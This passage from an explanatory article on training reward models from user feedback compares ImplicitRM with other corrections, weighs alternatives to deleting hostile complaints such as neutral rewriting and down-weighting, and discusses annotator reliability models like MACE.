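| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
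| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM outperforms the naive approach by much more than it outperforms the best alternative. The standard corrections sometimes did worse than no correction. They reweight the data on the assumption that the recorded labels are right, but many satisfied users in this data were recorded as dissatisfied.

Wang and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of the method, one that did not allow for silent approval and one that did not allow for differences in how readily people react. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 0.685 in one version and 0.646 in the other, so both parts seem to help. The paper's text and table differ on which score belongs to which version, so the results do not show which part matters more.

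In the simulation, the chance of a reaction depended on whether the user liked the answer, not on whether the conversation was casual or factual, so the simulation did not reproduce the difference that motivates the method. It also included no hostile feedback, and ImplicitRM has no way to represent a complaint because its only signal is approval. A developer could use ImplicitRM to study users who leave without giving feedback, but would need to change it before it could correct for a hostility filter.

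### What can developers do instead of deleting?

The simplest alternative is to keep the user's verdict and discard the wording, which takes almost no work when the user clicked a rating button. When the verdict appears only in a follow-up message, a classifier has to extract it and may mistake its target, for example by treating a complaint about the user's compiler as a complaint about the assistant. In long conversations, earlier insults also remain in the reward model's input, and the model may learn to give low scores to any answer that follows an insult.

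A developer can also use the reason for the complaint. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a framework that uses people's stated reasons to focus a reward model on relevant features and make it rely less on unrelated context. With the invoice complaint, such a model should learn to penalise sorting dates as text, not an accidental feature such as the program's length. The framework scores sequences of actions by agents, so its value for chat answers is unproven. It also cannot do much with a complaint such as "this is garbage", which gives no reason.

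#### Neutral rewriting

Developers can also use the neutral restatements that spare staff the abuse as training data. The restatements preserve the reason for each complaint as well as the negative judgment, so they suit pipelines like the one from Jin and colleagues, which turns complaints into revised answers. Rewriting takes one extra model call per complaint, plus some human checking.

The rewriting model may change the complaint. "You wiped my whole folder, you moron" could become "The user was dissatisfied with the file handling", which omits the most important fact, that the assistant deleted the folder. The model might also invent a reason for a bare "Nope", or misread a complaint in a dialect it handles poorly. Reviewers should therefore compare a sample of rewrites with the originals, and separately check rewrites of complaints from groups whose speech the model is likely to misread.

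#### Lower weights

Hostile feedback can also stay in the data with a reduced weight. This is easy to implement and works like a milder filter. The table shows the apparent satisfaction with E and M when every hostile rating has the same weight:

| Weight of a hostile rating | Type E | Type M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 82.6% | 71.1% |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| 1 (kept in full) | 60.0% | 70.0% |

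A weight of one half is enough to put M narrowly ahead again. The best weight for hostile complaints is the share that are sincere, which an audit can estimate. If a quarter of E's 280 hostile complaints are insincere, a weight of 0.75 counts them as 210, the number of sincere ones.

Weighting every complaint by the sincere share corrects only the total. Each sincere complaint still counts for too little and each false one for too much, so trolls who concentrate on a rare type of answer could distort its score. The sincere share may also differ between tasks, and a single weight would then be wrong for most of them.

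#### Estimating each person's reliability

Reliability models let a developer give less weight to careless or malicious annotators without removing them. MACE, one of the methods Fleisig and colleagues tested as a spam filter, estimates the probability that each annotator gives the true label. Normally, it keeps every label and gives more weight to annotators who seem competent.

When a question has two possible answers and annotators err independently, the vote of an annotator who is right with probability a, whichever answer is correct, should have a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and someone who clicks at random gets zero. A troll who is right only 5% of the time gets −2.9, so their votes count toward the opposite answer.

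These estimates require several people to judge the same answers. In Ilagan's experiments, each user rated about 20 messages. The method also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and every user must have given both labels at least once. Paid annotators can meet these conditions, but in an ordinary chat only one person sees each answer. User-level troll removal doesn't need shared answers because it compares each user with a model's predictions, but it depends on that model.

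Reliability models can also give annotators low competence scores for holding a minority view. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that members of the group under attack often disagree with most annotators about hate speech. Ivey and colleagues built a method that allows for such differences. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

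That method requires knowing each annotator's group, which many people would rather not disclose. *When the Majority is Wrong* describes models that could predict individual annotators' ratings from their answers to survey questions about their experiences online, which reduced the need for demographic details.
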